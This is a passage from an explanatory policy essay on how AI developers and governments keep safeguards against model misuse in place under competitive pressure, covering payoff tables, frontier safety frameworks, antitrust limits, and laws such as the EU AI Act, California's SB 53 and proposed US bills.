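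A delay could resolve part of this conflict. The institute could give the developer a fixed period to strengthen the safeguard, then publish the system's name with the original result. Security researchers do much the same when they give a software maker time to issue a patch before naming the product. A delay would work less well for open-weight models, because their developers cannot repair the copies people already have.

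## What keeps developers to these norms when rivals ignore them?

Developers have their own reasons to keep safeguards, since customers may leave and victims may sue if someone does great harm with an unguarded model. The law now adds to these reasons, mostly by requiring developers to publish and follow a safety plan. Voluntary promises are weaker than they look because several of the largest companies allow themselves to do less if their competitors are less careful.

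### The cost of being the only careful developer

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each must decide whether to keep strong safeguards. Safeguards cost a developer 1 in computing and delay. If only one developer relaxes its safeguards, it takes customers worth 2 from the other. Safeguards also reduce the risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. This protection is worth 3 to each developer if both keep their safeguards, but only 1 if just one does, because attackers can use the other model.

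| | B keeps its safeguards | B relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
| A relaxes them | A gets 3, B gets −2 | Both get 0 |

If two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep or relax their safeguards, both have a reason to relax. If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 3 by relaxing and 2 by keeping its own. If B relaxes, A gets 0 by relaxing and −2 by keeping its own. B faces the same choice, so both relax and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had kept their safeguards. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off. OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem in 2019, when two students published a copy of GPT-2 before the company had finished its staged release.

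Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one company paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

### When restraint still pays

A clear lead makes it easier for a developer to keep its safeguards. If B has no comparable model, A loses no customers by keeping them, and attackers can't switch to a model as capable as A's. A's payoff is then 2 for keeping its safeguards and 0 for relaxing them. This holds only while the lead lasts, and open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones at hacking in about half a year.

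Reputation and liability can also change the result. Suppose a developer that relaxes its safeguards can expect to lose L in lawsuits and lost trust. If L is more than 2, keeping the safeguards is better whatever the rival does. If L is less than 1, relaxing them is always better. If L is between 1 and 2, the developer does best to do the same as its rival. Its choice then depends on what it believes the rival will do, so credible promises and outside inspection can affect whether it keeps its safeguards.

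In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) suggest that L may be larger than companies assume. A company known for safety may attract customers, partners and staff. A company that weakens a safeguard because of a competitor will also find it hard to argue in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who contracts a lung disease after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have caused it. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all the owners liable.

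In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work and slowed its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in at Hugging Face as one reason for the stronger safeguards. That incident was only weeks old and the company had an unusual amount of trust to lose, so its response is weak evidence of what a developer would do without a recent breach.

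Even a developer without rivals may release a model too early, because the public bears most of the harm. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley" problem. Suppose a release would bring society $4 billion in benefits, including $1 billion in profit for the developer, which would have to pay for 5% of any harm. If the expected harm were $40 billion, the developer's share would be $2 billion, so it would hold the model back. If better safeguards cut the expected harm to $10 billion, its share would fall to $500 million, so it would release the model and society would lose $6 billion overall. A developer liable for a quarter of the harm would wait until the expected harm fell below $4 billion, when the release would start to benefit society.

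### Frontier safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities require which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six companies that made the promise but had not published a framework, including Zhipu AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models. DeepSeek and Alibaba never made the promise. The frameworks therefore don't cover several developers whose models attackers could use instead.

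A framework works as a set of if-then rules. On September 1, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Google calls its equivalent thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google assesses how much risk remains after safeguards and decides whether to accept it.

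Anthropic has changed its framework the most. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In October 2024, it added an exception for cases where a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with a policy that separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

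Anthropic's own plan still covers misuse. To prevent help with known chemical and biological weapons, the company says it will keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls, red-teaming and bounties. Under the higher industry-wide standard, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

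Anthropic promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic makes no promise for the case in the payoff table, where a close rival is careless, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

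In a November 10, 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models. Its promise to delay while in the lead now probably depends on whether it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. OpenAI and Google released strong competing models that month, so such evidence would be hard to find.

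Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Both reactions seem right as far as rivals are concerned, since a competitor won't be reassured by a promise that nobody believes or one that has just been withdrawn.

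### Permission to relax

Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six companies refer to competitors' models in some way when they judge their own risk. The versions below differ in how far they go.

| Framework | What the developer may do when others are less careful |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its safeguards, under several conditions |
| Google, April 2026 | Count other public models' abilities and safeguards when deciding whether its own remaining risk is acceptable |
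| Anthropic, July 2026 | Go ahead without meeting the industry-wide standard |
| Meta, February 2025 | Treat a model as critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |

OpenAI set the most explicit conditions. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

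These clauses rest on marginal risk, a sensible test when attackers already have an equally capable model without safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly says that certain measures protect society only if all relevant organizations adopt them. A marginal-risk clause might even discourage carelessness, because a rival that relaxed its safeguards would soon lose its advantage.

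Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply the idea reliably. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is, but Anthropic could not say for certain whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. The company would also have to know how good the rival's safeguards are, and companies keep many of those details private. Misjudging either could lead it to lower its own safeguards for no reason, and competitive pressure makes such errors more likely.

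Even if both judgments are right, attackers must also know about the careless rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. An extortionist who uses a hosted model may not have the chips to run an open-weight one. Attackers must also gain nothing from combining the two models. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely because different models have different strengths.

No aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival helps somewhat, but it still ties the company's minimum standard to the least careful developer.

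### What the frameworks promise about safeguards

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (met to the highest standard) and scored firm promises higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Criteria carried different weights, but the four areas they covered (identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance) counted equally. One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two more checked it for consistency.

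Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not adopting practices that a competitor had already put in writing.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for first on safeguards against misuse with 40%, and the others scored between 10% and 30%. The frameworks were better at naming safeguards than at committing anyone to a result.

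| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| A precise description of the safeguards for each level of danger | 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Google DeepMind |
| Proof that the safeguards will be good enough | 25% | Six companies |
| Outside verification of that proof | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |
| A measurable target, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate | 10% | No company scored higher |

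The lack of measurable targets matters most for the collective-action problem, because a company cannot check whether a rival has kept a promise with no number in it. Companies described protection against theft of their model weights more fully, with a top score of 74%, perhaps because they could borrow established practices from computer security.

Some promises also became weaker. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the August version of its policy it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. Google DeepMind added a comparison with competitors to the September 2025 version of its own policy. Neither company clearly justified its change.

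The scores apply to documents, so a company with good safeguards and a short framework could do badly. The criteria were deliberately demanding, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third overall. The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before the rewrite. The individual findings, such as the missing targets, are therefore more useful than the ranking.

### Sharing information without breaking antitrust law

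Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. For example, if one company finds a jailbreak that works on several models, it can warn the others before criminals use it on them. The forum has also published a list of suggested safeguards against biological misuse, which includes telling companies that make DNA about threats that developers have identified.

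Few companies have said exactly what they will share. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon described sharing threat patterns and responses through the forum, and that Anthropic committed to reporting potential weapons-related capabilities to it. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 25% or less on sharing information with industry and governments.

Antitrust law limits how much further competitors can go. They can warn each other about a jailbreak without restricting what anyone sells, but an agreement to hold back new models until safeguards are ready would restrict supply. US law is generally hostile to such agreements between competitors, even when they serve a good cause. Yet an agreement of this kind is the most direct solution to the problem shown in the payoff table.

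On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs cite the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as evidence of an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

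Each company can decide to slow down, and say so publicly, without making any agreement with its rivals. But a lawsuit can make lawyers wary of all conversations between competitors, including useful ones about safeguards. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance that clearly permits sharing jailbreaks and test results would remove much of the uncertainty without allowing companies to coordinate their releases.

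### What the law now requires

Unlike a voluntary promise, a law can penalize any developer it covers for relaxing safeguards. Three laws deal directly with the most advanced models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duty concerning misuse | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
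| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria and put in place safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the duties in the act apply whether or not a company signs. Williams and colleagues note that the code seems to let a company compare its protection against theft with that of open models. It is less clear whether a company may make the same comparison for its safeguards against misuse.

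California lets developers choose their own safeguards and penalizes them for breaking the frameworks they publish. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, since a company that writes "may" is harder to fine than one that writes "will". In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. According to the document, OpenAI's older framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. If other companies do the same, their most ambitious promises may end up in the documents that regulators are least able to enforce.

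A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour, so one Californian fine of that size would hardly affect its decision about when to release a model. In Europe, the same company could be fined up to $300 million.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how much control they would give the government over safeguards against misuse.

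| Proposal | Main influence on safeguards | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval comes late, when the model is already finished |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

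The MONITOR Act would do most to change the payoff table, because neither developer could gain customers by releasing an advanced model with weak safeguards. The SAFE AI Act would let the government learn the most about safeguards while a company was still building them. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability fits an agent that attacks the wrong network better than misuse, where a person intends the attack.

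None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. But a US regulator would have little power over weights that someone publishes abroad, so American developers could still cite a careless foreign rival as a reason to ignore the norms. Proposals to check customers who rent computing power would cover some users of those weights.

### Rules on research itself

Governments could also restrict the research that produces dangerous capabilities, provided they could tell whether others were complying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how they might check. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has in mind an international halt to superintelligence development, but most of the same difficulties would arise in restricting research that is dangerous because it could be misused.

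The main difficulty is that useful experiments can be very small. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 calculations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, eight chips finish that many in less than four days. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Testing whether a method still works in a very large model takes far more computing and is easier to detect.

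Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or encourage it, although some are not ready for use. Several have precedents elsewhere:

- Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission has done, with more than $2 billion in awards since 2010.
- Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- An AI system could read a company's research code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets.
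- An international body could search a suspected site at short notice. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows this, but no country has ever used the right.

People may be easier to monitor than chips, since Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. A ban would also deter most law-abiding companies and investors. Scher guesses that it would reduce work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. But as AI systems take over more of the research, monitoring researchers will reveal less, because anyone can copy a small model and run it in private.

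The outlook is worse for misuse. Many published hacking agents use existing models and need no large training run, so an inspector looking for big clusters of chips would miss them. Restrictions on such work will have to rely mostly on review by universities and conferences, whose ethics rules already have some influence over what researchers publish.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one stated aim. The draft covers running restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or APIs.

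The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. It would therefore not affect the open-weight Chinese models people already have, and would probably slow new releases only a little. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

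### Do safety rules entrench large companies?

Critics of safety rules argue that only large companies can afford them. A compliance program that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10% at one that earns $50 million. Large developers may then welcome rules that keep competitors out, and fewer competitors would mean higher prices and more power for those that remain.

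The assessment of the frameworks partly supports the critics. Magic and Cohere, two of the smaller companies, were among the three lowest scorers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers did best, but several of those companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, are large.

Lawmakers usually respond to this objection by exempting small companies. California's strictest duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. Anthropic likewise recommends that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Such exemptions address most of the objection, since a start-up that builds a tax assistant on someone else's model has nothing to file.

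The exemption leaves a gap, however, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A small company can produce a dangerous model by distilling a larger one or fine-tuning an open-weight one. Regulators could close the gap by basing duties on what a model can do and having a public body, such as UK AISI, test small companies' models for free. Small companies would still have to fix whatever the testers found, but they would not need to pay for their own testing departments.
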